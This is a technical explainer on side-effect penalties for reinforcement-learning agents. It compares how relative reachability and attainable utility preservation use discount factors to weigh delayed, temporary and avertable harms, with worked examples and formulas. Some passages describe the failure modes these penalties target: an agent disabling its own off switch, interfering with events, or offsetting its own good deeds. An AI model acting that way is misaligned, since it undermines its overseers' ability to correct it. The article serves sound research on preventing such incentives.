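# Discount factors in side-effect penalties: how attainable utility and relative reachability treat delayed effects

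## What do these penalties measure, and where do discount factors enter?

A side-effect penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from a reinforcement-learning agent's reward, in proportion to how much the agent has changed its environment. It is meant to discourage damage that the reward leaves out. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) are two such penalties, both from 2018. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach the various states of its environment. AUP measures how much the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals has changed. Both formulas contain discount factors, which are numbers at or just below 1. A factor below 1 makes distant events count for less than near ones. Discount factors help determine whether the agent is penalized for an effect that arrives late, that soon ends, or that the agent could still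 prevent.

The usual example is a robot carrying a box across a room with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward covers only the delivery and the time it takes, the best plan is to go straight through the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need another for scratching furniture, and so on for everything else in the room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, thought such case-by-case penalties unlikely to scale to complex environments and looked for a general penalty to weigh against the task reward. With a general penalty, the robot goes round the vase because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the few steps saved. A robot making an omelette still breaks eggs, because the reward for the omelette is large and there is no other way to get it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP,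 Victoria Krakovna defined an agent's side effect as an impact on the environment that is "unnecessary for achieving its objective".

### Terms from reinforcement learning

An agent in reinforcement learning acts in discrete time steps. The *state* is everything about the environment that matters for what happens next. Here, that means the positions of the robot, the box and the vase, and whether the vase is whole. At each step the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. One of the actions, the *no-op*, is to do nothing for one time step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state.

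The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), sets the exchange rate between rewards now and rewards later. A reward that lies k steps ahead counts for γᵏ times its face value. The *value* of a state is the expected sum of the rewards that follow from it, weighted in this way:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

A *value function* assigns such a number to every state. The number depends on the policy, and "value" here means value under the best available policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the best policy. Q(s, no-op) is what the agent can still obtain after idling for one step.

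Two conversions make discount factors easier to interpret. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1−γ) steps. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), the same as an undiscounted reward of 1 at each step over that horizon. The *half-life*, ln(½)/ln(γ), is the number of steps it takes a reward's weight to fall by half. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps and the half-life about 7. At 0.99 they are 100 and 69, and at 0.996 they are 250 and 173, so raising γ from 0.99 by just 0.006 more than doubles how far ahead the agent looks. Experiments on side-effect penalties mostly use gridworlds, small environments laid out like a game board, and their episodes can be very short by comparison. One lasts 20 steps, over which a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward's weight by only about 18 percent.

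### The penalized reward and its baseline

With a penalty added, the agent's reward at time step t becomes

r(sₜ) − β · d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

where sₜ is the current state, s′ₜ is the *baseline*, the state that serves as the standard of comparison, and d is the *deviation measure*, the formula that turns the difference between the two into a number. The factor β sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a review of the field, use the same form (with λ in place of β) to cover most of the published proposals. Its advantage is that a designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately.

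Three baselines are common in the literature. The *starting state* s₀ is the state in which the episode began. The *inaction baseline* sₜ⁽⁰⁾ is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. The *stepwise inaction baseline* sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ is the state that would exist now if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing. The superscript gives the time step at which the imagined inaction begins.

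The choice of baseline changes both what counts as an effect and when. Suppose that the robot breaks a vase at step 4, and that at step 6 a person eats a piece of sushi from a conveyor belt, as they would have done without the robot. Under the starting-state baseline, both changes raise the penalty at step 10, because the vase was whole and the sushi uneaten at the start. An agent can lower this penalty by snatching the sushi away, which is an instance of interference, or preventing changes that would have happened without the agent. Under the inaction baseline, only the vase counts, because the sushi would have been eaten anyway. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, nothing counts at step 10, because a no-op at step 9 would have left the vase just as broken. The agent was penalized for the vase earlier, at the step that broke it, because a no-op then would have left it whole.

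The agent can observe the starting state directly, but for an inaction baseline it needs a simulator or some other model to work out what would have happened if it had done nothing. Inaction baselines also assume there is a harmless way to do nothing. Gridworlds usually provide one, but as Krakovna conceded on AXRP, "doing nothing" has no such clear meaning in the real world. For example, a car on a winding road will crash if the agent driving it does nothing.

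### Three ways to measure the deviation

Unreachability and relative reachability both start from a function R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γᵣᴺ ]

Here N is the number of steps the journey takes and γᵣ is a discount factor. If the agent can never arrive, R is 0. If γᵣ = 1, travel time has no effect and R is the highest probability of ever arriving.

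*Unreachability* is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), the difficulty of getting from the current state to the baseline state. It depends on whether the agent can get back, not on how much the agent has destroyed. If a room has two vases that nobody can mend and γᵣ = 1, breaking one vase makes the baseline unreachable and raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so breaking the other doesn't increase it.

*Relative reachability* removes this defect by comparing access to every state rather than to the baseline alone:

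d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. The room with two vases has four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, both broken. All four are reachable from the state with both whole. After the agent breaks the first vase only two remain reachable, so the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks the other one as well only a single state remains, and the penalty rises to 3/4.

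*Attainable utility*, the deviation measure behind AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task, and the measure records how far the best obtainable value on each has moved:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ | Vᵢ(s′ₜ) − Vᵢ(sₜ) |

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, write the penalty with Q-values instead, as a charge on taking action a in state s:

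Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

This version already includes the stepwise inaction baseline, because it compares the action with a no-op at the same moment. In both terms of the difference, the agent then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can. Turner and colleagues also divide the sum by a reference amount, such as one based on the no-op's total auxiliary value, so that the penalty does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. In their main experiments, they drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, each assigning every state a number between 0 and 1.

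R(x; y) is the value function of an agent that receives a reward of 1 on reaching y and nothing otherwise. Relative reachability therefore compares attainable values, with one auxiliary goal per state. Relative reachability and attainable utility both fit the pattern Σᵢ wᵢ · f( Vᵢ(s′ₜ) − Vᵢ(sₜ) ), where the wᵢ are weights and f converts each difference into a penalty.

The main remaining choice is how f treats gains. The *truncated difference*, f(x) = max(x, 0), counts only losses relative to the baseline, while the *absolute difference*, f(x) = |x|, counts every change. Turner and colleagues give the example of a vacuuming robot. If it topples a table to clean underneath, it becomes less able to set the table. If it happens to switch on a stove burner, it becomes quicker at making an omelette. The absolute difference penalizes both changes, but the truncated difference penalizes only the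 first. Relative reachability in its original form uses the truncated difference, and AUP uses the absolute difference. Counting gains is useful because an agent that disables its own off switch typically gains ability and loses none. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing every gain can also discourage the agent from making changes that people would welcome.

The choices of baseline and deviation measure interact. As Krakovna put it in *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of both research groups' work, the deviation measure acts as a filter on the baseline. A poor baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere or to undo its own work, and a suitable deviation measure can sometimes suppress that reason. But a better baseline can't fix a flawed deviation measure in the same way, since no baseline makes unreachability sensitive to the amount of damage.

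### How the two proposals developed

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind designed relative reachability to fix problems with two earlier approaches. Safe exploration methods kept the agent able to return to its starting state, which gave it a reason to stop irreversible events it hadn't caused. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed measuring the distance from a world in which the agent was never switched on, but a plain distance is the same whether the agent causes an irreversible event or prevents one. Relative reachability takes the asymmetry of reachability from safe exploration and the inaction baseline from Armstrong and Levinstein.

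Alexander Turner set out AUP later in 2018 in an online essay, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which also listed objections to relative reachability. He expected the inaction baseline to make an agent "incredibly clingy", because the agent would go on preserving opportunities from a course of events that the world had long since left. He also doubted that anyone could supply the state representation and distance metric that relative reachability would need outside toy problems. The essay's penalty measured attainable utility without a discount factor, over a fixed number of steps, giving full weight to outcomes within that window and none to later ones.

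Turner and his co-authors introduced the discount in their 2019 paper, when they switched to Q-values that an agent can learn by trial and error. The same paper introduced the stepwise inaction baseline and presented relative reachability as a special case of AUP. Turner and his co-authors credited AUP's better test results largely to the baseline and the absolute difference, and predicted that relative reachability would do as well with both. Krakovna and her colleagues revised their own paper that year, adopting the stepwise baseline and adding "stepwise" to the title. They also tested both attainable utility and relative reachability with every combination of baseline and difference. In her interview, Krakovna later described the two measures as variations of one idea. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli have since applied AUP to larger, randomly generated environments based on Conway's Game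 of Life, using a single random auxiliary reward function, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

### Four discounts, two symbols

A penalized agent can have four discount factors, each applying to a different stretch of time. The *task discount* is the agent's ordinary γ. It applies to the whole penalized reward, so a penalty k steps from now has weight γᵏ in today's decision. It also affects the total penalty for a deviation of constant size d that begins k steps from now and never ends. Under the inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty at every step, for a discounted total of β·d·γᵏ/(1−γ). Under the stepwise baseline, it receives the penalty only once, for a total of β·d·γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, the first total is 100 times the second. The same β can therefore severely hinder the agent with one baseline and have a negligible effect with the other. Krakovna and colleagues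 searched eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, for every penalty in every environment.

The *reachability discount*, γᵣ in the formula for R, applies to the steps the agent would need to reach a state, whether or not it ever goes there. The *auxiliary discount* is used in an auxiliary value function and applies to the delay before auxiliary reward arrives. Reachability is a special case of value, but the two behave differently when the discount factor is near 1. R never exceeds 1, even without discounting, whereas an auxiliary reward received at every step has infinite undiscounted value. Krakovna and colleagues tested reachability at both 0.99 and 1 but left out the undiscounted version of attainable utility, citing convergence issues.

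The *rollout discount* sets how much the later steps of an inaction rollout count. An inaction rollout is an optional simulation of a future in which the agent does nothing from a given state onward. Designers add rollouts so that a stepwise comparison can include effects that have not appeared yet.

Neither paper gives each of these its own symbol.

| Discount | Time it applies to | Krakovna and colleagues (2019 revision) | Turner and colleagues |
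|---|---|---|---|
| Task | from now until a reward or penalty falls | γ | γ, by default 0.996 |
| Reachability | steps needed to reach a state | γᵣ, set to 0.99 or 1 | γ, 0.996, in their relative reachability agent |
| Auxiliary | wait for auxiliary reward | γᵣ, set to 0.99 | γ, by default 0.996 |
| Rollout | steps of simulated inaction | γ | none: they compare the states at step 9 only |

The double use of γᵣ is harmless because each agent in those experiments has either a reachability measure or an attainable-utility measure. The double use of γ matters more. Turner and colleagues' learning rule uses a single γ to update both the task's Q-values and the auxiliary ones, so varying γ changes both the agent's patience about its own task and the penalty's sensitivity to remote goals. Their results cannot separate the two effects. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, a designer can adjust γᵣ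 alone, but cannot make the rollout more far-sighted without also making the agent more patient.

Suppose the robot loosens a shelf bracket as it passes, and the vase slides off 69 steps later. A task discount of 0.99 would halve the weight of a penalty applied when the vase breaks. The baseline and the other three discounts determine whether a penalty is applied then, when the bracket comes loose, or not at all.

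## What does the discount in a reachability measure penalize?

The reachability discount γᵣ makes an option count for less the more steps the agent would need to reach it. An *option* is any state the agent could bring about, such as the one in which the vase is whole and the robot stands at the door. If γᵣ is 1, relative reachability in its original, truncated form penalizes the agent only for options it has lost or made less certain. If γᵣ is below 1, the measure also penalizes the agent for options that have become slower to reach, but neither setting measures how long a harm will take to arrive.

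### From travel time to probability

Reachability, R(x; y), is the expected value of γᵣᴺ under the best policy, where N is the number of steps from x to y. A program can compute it without listing policies, by working backward from the target:

R(y; y) = 1

R(x; y) = γᵣ · maxₐ Σ_z p(z | x, a) · R(z; y), for x ≠ y

Here p(z | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state z. Each step toward the target multiplies its reachability by γᵣ, so at γᵣ = 0.99, a target three deterministic steps away has a reachability of 0.99³, or about 0.970.

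Krakovna and colleagues prove that as γᵣ approaches 1, R(x; y) approaches its undiscounted value, the highest probability of ever reaching y. For a single policy, the proof separates trajectories that reach y from those that never do. If a trajectory reaches y, N is finite and γᵣᴺ approaches 1, while a trajectory that never reaches y contributes 0 for every γᵣ below 1. The policy's discounted score therefore approaches its probability of reaching y. Because the best policy can change with γᵣ, the proof bounds the maximum over policies from both sides. The maximum can't exceed the highest probability of reaching y, since no policy's discounted score exceeds its own probability of reaching y. It also can't fall below the discounted score of the policy most likely to reach y, which approaches that highest probability, so the maximum approaches it too.

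The best policy sometimes changes with the discount. Suppose the robot can reach a room by a 20-step corridor or by a 5-step shortcut that has a one in ten chance of trapping it permanently. At γᵣ = 0.99, the shortcut scores 0.9 × 0.99⁵ = 0.856 and the corridor scores 0.99²⁰ = 0.818, so the room's reachability is the shortcut's score, 0.856. Above a γᵣ of roughly 0.993, the corridor scores higher, and at γᵣ = 1 the room's reachability is 1.

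At γᵣ = 1, if the agent can idle in x, any value at least as high as those of the neighbouring states satisfies the recursion's equation for x. The calculation therefore has to start from 0 and work upward. Krakovna and colleagues do this in their experiments, where the agent treats every state as unreachable from every other until it has found a path.

In a deterministic environment, undiscounted reachability is therefore either 1 or 0, and the agent is penalized for losing an option only if the option is gone completely. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan objected that people can mend vases, so breaking one need not make the intact-vase states unreachable. Krakovna replied that the discounted version handles this case, because mending takes time and the intact-vase states are then further away than if the robot had gone around the vase. If mending takes 30 steps, the reachability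 of the intact vase falls by 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26 at γᵣ = 0.99, but does not fall at γᵣ = 1.

### The two-vase example

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) work through the full arithmetic for a room with two vases that can't be mended, in an appendix to *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the revised version of their first paper. The agent's task is to do nothing. It can break either vase in one step, and it has just broken vase 1. In the baseline, both vases are whole.

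| State | Reachability from the baseline | Reachability from the current state | Loss | Counted after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | γᵣ | 1 | γᵣ − 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | γᵣ | 0 | γᵣ | γᵣ |
| Both broken | γᵣ² | γᵣ | γᵣ² − γᵣ | 0 |

The average over the four states is ¼(1 + γᵣ). At γᵣ = 0.99 that comes to 0.4975, slightly less than the undiscounted 0.5.

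Discounting lowers the penalty here, although it is supposed to make the measure stricter. The damage removes options permanently and doesn't make any slower to reach, so the discount adds nothing to the penalty. It also reduces the penalty for losing one of the two options, the room with only vase 2 broken, because that state was one step away before the damage. If the agent then breaks vase 2 as well, the penalty rises to ¼(1 + 2γᵣ), which is 0.745 at γᵣ = 0.99, compared with 0.75 undiscounted.

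Two rows of the table have negative losses, because breaking vase 1 brings the agent a step closer to the states in which vase 1 is broken. Truncation drops these negative losses. The absolute difference would count them, and the penalty at γᵣ = 0.99 would then be 0.5025, slightly above the undiscounted figure. Whether discounting raises or lowers the penalty for an irreversible act thus depends on how the designer treats gains in reachability.

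The same appendix compares the room where vase 1 is broken with a baseline where vase 2 is broken instead. This could happen if vase 2 had been about to fall and the agent saved it but broke vase 1. The penalty is then ¼ at every γᵣ, because the only state lost is the baseline state, which is zero steps from the baseline and so isn't discounted. The state with both vases broken is one step from both the current state and the baseline, so it adds no penalty.

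### Lost options and slower options

The general rule in a deterministic environment takes one line. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give each state's contribution as the discount raised to the state's distance from the baseline, minus the discount raised to its distance from the current state, or 0 if the result is negative. For an option that lies n steps from the baseline and m steps further than that from the current state, the contribution is

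γᵣⁿ − γᵣⁿ⁺ᵐ = γᵣⁿ(1 − γᵣᵐ)

If the option is lost, m is infinite and the contribution is γᵣⁿ. The next table gives example contributions before division by the number of states.

| Distance from the baseline | What has happened to the option | γᵣ = 0.9 | γᵣ = 0.99 | γᵣ = 0.999 | γᵣ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 steps further | 0.227 | 0.086 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 100 steps further | 0.349 | 0.573 | 0.094 | 0 |
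| 10 steps | lost | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 100 steps | 10 steps further | below 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 100 steps further | below 0.001 | 0.232 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 100 steps | lost | below 0.001 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 1 |

The factor γᵣⁿ sets how much weight the measure gives to an option n steps away. At γᵣ = 0.9, an agent can destroy something 100 steps away with almost no penalty. The factor 1 − γᵣᵐ is the penalty for delaying an option by m steps, as a fraction of the penalty for losing it, and it does not depend on how far away the option was. A delay counts for half as much as a loss when m equals the half-life of the discount. At γᵣ = 0.99 the half-life is 69 steps, so the measure penalizes blocking a doorway for 69 steps half as much as walling it up. A designer who thinks the blockage is much less than half as bad should choose a higher γᵣ.

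As γᵣ rises, one factor grows and the other shrinks, so the penalty for a given delay peaks at an intermediate γᵣ. If an option 10 steps away becomes 100 steps further away, the penalty peaks at about 0.72, when γᵣ is roughly 0.976. At a γᵣ of 0.9, the penalty for this delay is practically the same as for losing the option permanently. At 0.999, it is about a tenth of the penalty for permanent loss.

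A discounted measure penalizes delay, so it also penalizes harmless movement. Every step takes the agent farther from some states, and truncation ignores the states it gets closer to. Krakovna and colleagues calculate the effect for the robot with the box, using four states (the start, a point halfway round the vase, the goal with the vase whole, and the goal with the vase broken). Averaged over these states, going straight through the vase incurs a single penalty of ¼(1 + γᵣ + γᵣ²). The detour takes two steps and incurs a total penalty of ½(1 − γᵣ²). At γᵣ = 0.99 the penalties are 0.743 and 0.010, so any reasonable penalty weight β sends the robot round. At γᵣ = 0.4 they are 0.39 and 0.42, so the detour is penalized more, and increasing β only strengthens the robot's preference for breaking the vase. The penalties are equal at a γᵣ of about 0.43. That is far below what a designer would be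 likely to choose, but the example is very small, and in a larger environment the penalties for the steps of a detour add up.

Discounting can also penalize good deeds for the same reason. If the agent lifts a vase off a conveyor belt that would have broken it, the broken-vase state moves from zero steps away to one, and the agent incurs a penalty of 1 − γᵣ for that state. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* notes that the undiscounted penalty for the rescue is zero because the agent can reverse it. The small discounted penalty can make the agent put the vase back, which is an example of offsetting.

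### How far away an option is, and how long until harm arrives

N in the formula counts the steps in a path the agent could take, not the time until something breaks. A γᵣ close to 1 therefore doesn't mean far-sightedness about harm, though a task discount close to 1 does roughly mean far-sightedness about reward.

Suppose the robot takes a vase from a shelf and sets it on a moving belt, which will carry it over the edge in k steps. Putting it back on the shelf would take j steps, and there is still time to do so. In the baseline, the vase is on the shelf. Whatever the robot could have done from the baseline it can still do, after spending j steps to restore the vase. So for every state s,

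R(sₜ; s) ≥ γᵣʲ · R(s′ₜ; s)

and the average loss can't exceed 1 − γᵣʲ. With j = 2, the relative reachability penalty is at most 0.02 at γᵣ = 0.99 and exactly 0 at γᵣ = 1. The number k has dropped out. The bound is the same whether the vase will fall in 3 steps or in 300.

Reachability treats a harm that the robot could still avert as not having happened, because it takes a maximum over policies. To measure how easily the robot can reach a state with an intact vase, the calculation uses the policy that is best at reaching that state, and that policy first rescues the vase. Whether the robot actually intends to rescue it makes no difference.

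Changing γᵣ does not make the penalty distinguish between a vase that is safe where it stands and one that is on its way to the floor. Lowering γᵣ to 0.9 raises the bound to 0.19, but the same bound would apply if the robot left the vase on a sturdy table two steps from the shelf. A lower γᵣ raises the penalty for displacement in general, and moving γᵣ closer to 1 shrinks it in both cases.

The penalty rises sharply only when the robot can no longer save the vase. Suppose the belt takes 30 steps to carry the vase to the edge, and the robot waits beside it, two steps from restoring the vase. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty stays at or below 0.02 through step 28 and jumps at step 29. If the robot has wandered off and would need 12 steps to return and restore the vase, the penalty jumps at step 19, when the vase is still whole and 11 steps from the edge. The jump can therefore come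 long after the act that caused the harm and some time before the harm itself.

Exact reachability penalizes a harm as soon as nobody can avert it. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. They say that a comparison with the stepwise baseline misses this delayed effect, because the broken vase is the default outcome by the time the vase hits the ground. That is correct for a measure that looks only at the vase's present condition, but the example is less apt for exact reachability. Once the agent lets go, no policy leads back to an intact vase on the windowsill, so the agent loses those options and incurs the penalty at the moment of release, however long the fall takes. The belt is a better example of an effect that escapes the penalty, and Krakovna and colleagues use it for the same purpose in the revised paper.

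All of this assumes that the agent knows the true reachabilities. An agent that has never seen a dropped vase land cannot know which states the drop makes unreachable.

### Large state spaces

Exact relative reachability requires a value of R for every pair of states, or a million values for an environment with 1,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues accept that this is intractable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states instead. In a large environment, the agent may also never return to exactly the same state. For example, a robot that puts a vase back one millimetre to the left has not exactly restored the room's original state.

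Their *similarity-based reachability* gives partial credit for coming close. The designer supplies a distance δ between states, and the similarity of two states is e^(−δ), which is 1 if they are identical and falls toward 0 as they differ more. The discounted version is

R(x; y) = max over policies of Σₖ (1 − γᵣ) · γᵣᵏ · E[ e^(−δ(xₖ, y)) ]

where xₖ is the state the agent is in after k steps from x. The weights (1 − γᵣ)γᵣᵏ add up to 1, so R is a weighted average of how similar the agent's surroundings are to the target over the whole future, with early steps counting most. As γᵣ approaches 1, the early steps lose their special weight and R approaches the best similarity the agent can attain in the long run.

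In this version, the discount determines how the measure trades off speed against closeness. Suppose the robot can restore a room to a similarity of 0.9 in 5 steps or restore it perfectly in 50, but cannot do one after the other. Suppose also that similarity stays near 0 until the robot finishes. At γᵣ = 0.99, the quick job scores 0.86 and the perfect one 0.61. Without discounting, they score 0.9 and 1.

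Krakovna and colleagues show that the similarity-based formula reduces to the original γᵣᴺ if δ is 0 for identical states and infinite for all others. Their proof assumes that the agent stays in the target state after reaching it. This is harmless for a vase on a shelf, but in environments that change on their own, some states cannot last, such as the one in which a moving belt has carried the vase exactly halfway. The similarity-based measure gives these passing states almost no weight. If such a state is 10 steps away and lasts a single step, its reachability at γᵣ = 0.99 is 0.904 under the original measure and 0.009 under the similarity-based one. Without discounting, the values are 1 and 0.

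The choice of δ can also matter more than the choice of γᵣ. If δ compares camera images, a room with a broken vase may be only 0.05 away from the same room with the vase whole. After breaking the vase, the agent is still in a state with a similarity of 0.95 to the one it destroyed, so losing that state adds at most about 0.05 to the penalty at any discount. This lends some support to Turner's doubt that anyone could supply a suitable metric outside toy problems.

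### Costs other than time

In their revised paper, Krakovna and colleagues list as an open problem that discounted reachability depends on the time it takes to reach a state but not on the reward received along the way. A state one step away has reachability γᵣ even if that step incurs a large negative reward. They suggest adding a term for reward but do not work it out.

The discount doesn't account for what the agent must sacrifice to prevent a harm. If the robot can save the vase on the belt only by dropping the box it was sent to deliver, the rescue is still j steps away, and the penalty for leaving the vase there is no higher than if the robot could save it without dropping the box. An auxiliary reward function like those in AUP can include this sacrifice, because the designer can give a negative reward to the states the agent must pass through on the way.

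## How does the discount in an auxiliary value function weight late and temporary losses?

An auxiliary value function adds up reward over time, so its discount factor γ weights a loss by when it begins and how long it lasts. The AUP penalty mostly reflects brief, immediate changes when γ is low, such as the agent taking a step, and lasting losses when γ is high, including ones that begin much later. With the reachability discount, the timing of a harm makes no difference.

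### The full penalty

Turner and colleagues define the reward of an AUP agent as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where Penalty(s, a) is, as before, the sum of the absolute differences between the auxiliary Q-values of the action and those of the no-op, and

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

The coefficient λ corresponds to β in the general formula. Scale is the total value the agent could still obtain on the auxiliary goals if it idled for one step, so the quotient is the share of that total that the action changes. The auxiliary rewards must be positive because otherwise Scale could be zero or negative.

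The coefficient λ is easiest to interpret when an action ends the episode, because the agent can then collect no more auxiliary reward and Penalty/Scale is 1. In gridworlds that give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then end, the agent therefore receives 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

A designer can also divide the penalty by that of some mild reference action. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying all auxiliary rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, then leaves the scaled penalty unchanged. With the Scale above as the divisor, this holds only for multiplication. Adding b to every reward adds b/(1−γ) to every Q-value, which cancels in Penalty but not in Scale.

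### Deriving the weights

Suppose an action lowers the auxiliary reward the agent can collect by c per step, starting k steps from now and lasting m steps. The difference between the two Q-values is

cγᵏ + cγᵏ⁺¹ + … + cγᵏ⁺ᵐ⁻¹ = γᵏ(1 − γᵐ) · c/(1 − γ)

For a permanent loss, m is infinite and the factor (1 − γᵐ) becomes 1.

Suppose the agent could have collected a steady auxiliary reward of r per step after a no-op. Scale is then r/(1−γ), and dividing the loss by it gives (c/r) · γᵏ(1 − γᵐ). If the action removes all of that reward while the loss lasts, c equals r and the weight is γᵏ(1 − γᵐ).

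| Loss of all auxiliary reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, starting in 20 steps | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Permanent, starting in 100 steps | below 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 5 steps long, starting now | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 50 steps long, starting now | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 5 steps long, starting in 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

At γ = 0.9, a five-step disruption that starts immediately weighs more than three times as much as a permanent loss that starts 20 steps later. At γ = 0.996, the permanent loss weighs about 47 times as much as the disruption.

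Suppose the agent drops the vase from a high-rise, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the vase is whole. If the fall lasts 20 steps, the loss of the vase has a weight of γ²⁰ at the moment of release, which is 0.12 for γ = 0.9, 0.82 for γ = 0.99 and 0.92 for γ = 0.996. Relative reachability would give the same penalty for a fall of any length. Under the stepwise baseline, later penalties never make up for the part that discounting removes, because one step after release the vase is falling whether the agent acts or not.

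The formula covers only losses that remain when the agent pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can. If the agent could still catch the vase without giving up any auxiliary reward, c and the penalty are both 0 for every γ.

Dividing by Scale changes how each action's penalty compares with the task reward, but not how the penalties of two actions in the same state compare with each other. Without the division, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.996 increases what the five-step disruption (at c = 1) adds to the penalty from 4.1 to 5.0, and what the permanent loss 20 steps away adds from 1.2 to 231. A designer who raised γ would also have to lower λ to keep lasting losses from outweighing the task reward. The same is true of the later version of AUP that Turner and colleagues built for environments based on the Game of Life, which drops Scale, averages over the auxiliary goals instead, and sets γ to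 0.97. A permanent loss of 1 per step adds about 33 to that penalty, and would add 100 at γ = 0.99.

AUP weights gains by the same formula as losses, because it penalizes changes in both directions. But it takes the absolute difference only after adding up each goal's reward over time, so a gain can cancel a loss on the same goal. If an action makes the agent lose five steps of auxiliary reward now and gain five extra steps of equal reward starting 20 steps later, the net weight is 0.36 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.009 at 0.99. Some later designs ignore net gains. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, keeps the stepwise baseline but averages only the negative changes in the auxiliary Q-values.

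### Why a low discount factor penalizes movement

Turner and colleagues' Game of Life paper contains a bound on the penalty for reversible changes. If the agent can get from state x to state y and back, with certainty and in at most k steps each way, then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1,

| V(x) − V(y) | ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

The proof considers an agent in x that would do better in y. At worst, the agent moves to y, earns nothing on the way, and then collects the full value of y. The bound is the formula for a temporary loss with c = 1, no delay and a length of k steps. Divided by the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), the bound is 1 − γᵏ, which has the same form as the limit on relative reachability for a vase that the robot could still put back.

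Walking is the most common reversible change. Suppose each auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step for standing on one particular square of an open grid. From n steps away, the goal's value is γⁿ/(1−γ). Compared with idling, a step toward the square raises that value by a fraction 1/γ − 1, and a step away lowers it by a fraction 1 − γ. Neither fraction depends on n, so each goal adds to the penalty in proportion to its value, however far away it is.

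With λ = 0.67, the penalty for each step is then at least about 0.067 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0027 at γ = 0.996. Reaching the goal gives the agent a net gain of 0.33. Five steps cancel that gain at γ = 0.9, while it takes more than 120 at γ = 0.996. Random rewards spread over many states weaken this effect because the agent will often find good squares in several directions. Turner and colleagues still observed a substantial movement penalty at low γ in their gridworlds.

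### Why attainable utility needs a discount

At γ = 1, AUP may have to compare two infinite values. Suppose an action makes the agent miss five steps of a reward of 1 per step that otherwise continues forever. The total is infinite with or without the action, so the difference is undefined, even though the agent has lost 5. AUP's Scale term is also infinite. Turner and colleagues therefore require γ to be below 1.

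Undiscounted attainable utility can fail to converge under the learning rule that Krakovna and colleagues use. When the agent moves from state x to state y, the rule raises the stored value of x to u(x) + γᵣV(y) if that is higher, where u(x) is the auxiliary reward in x. Suppose the agent idles in a state with reward 0.5, so that x and y are the same. At γᵣ = 0.99, the stored value converges to 50. At γᵣ = 1, it grows by 0.5 with every update, without limit. Reachability avoids this problem because the agent receives a target's reward only once, on arrival.

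Multiplying each value by 1 − γ keeps it finite as γ approaches 1, and the product approaches the best long-run average reward per step. In that limit, every temporary loss has weight 0, and every permanent loss has full weight however late it begins. Undiscounted reachability similarly distinguishes options the agent has permanently lost from those it can still regain.

The factor 1 − γ also appears in the future-task method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, which rewards the agent for tasks it could still complete. As *Be Considerate* (2021) restates the method, the agent receives β(1−γ) · Σᵢ F(i)Vᵢ at each ordinary step and β · Σᵢ F(i)Vᵢ in a terminal state, where F(i) is the weight of task i. Each task gives its reward only once, so the values Vᵢ would be bounded without the factor. The factor's purpose is to make staying forever in a state with a given set of options give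 the agent the same total reward as ending the episode with those options.

Another way to avoid infinite values is to not sum over time. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an AUP-style penalty on the change in expected auxiliary utilities. Each utility is a function of the state and lies between 0 and 1. One of them is 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. This penalty can't diverge, but it has no term for duration, so disabling the switch for five steps gets the same penalty as disabling it permanently, unless the designer chooses a utility that accounts for future states.

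### When attainable utility becomes relative reachability

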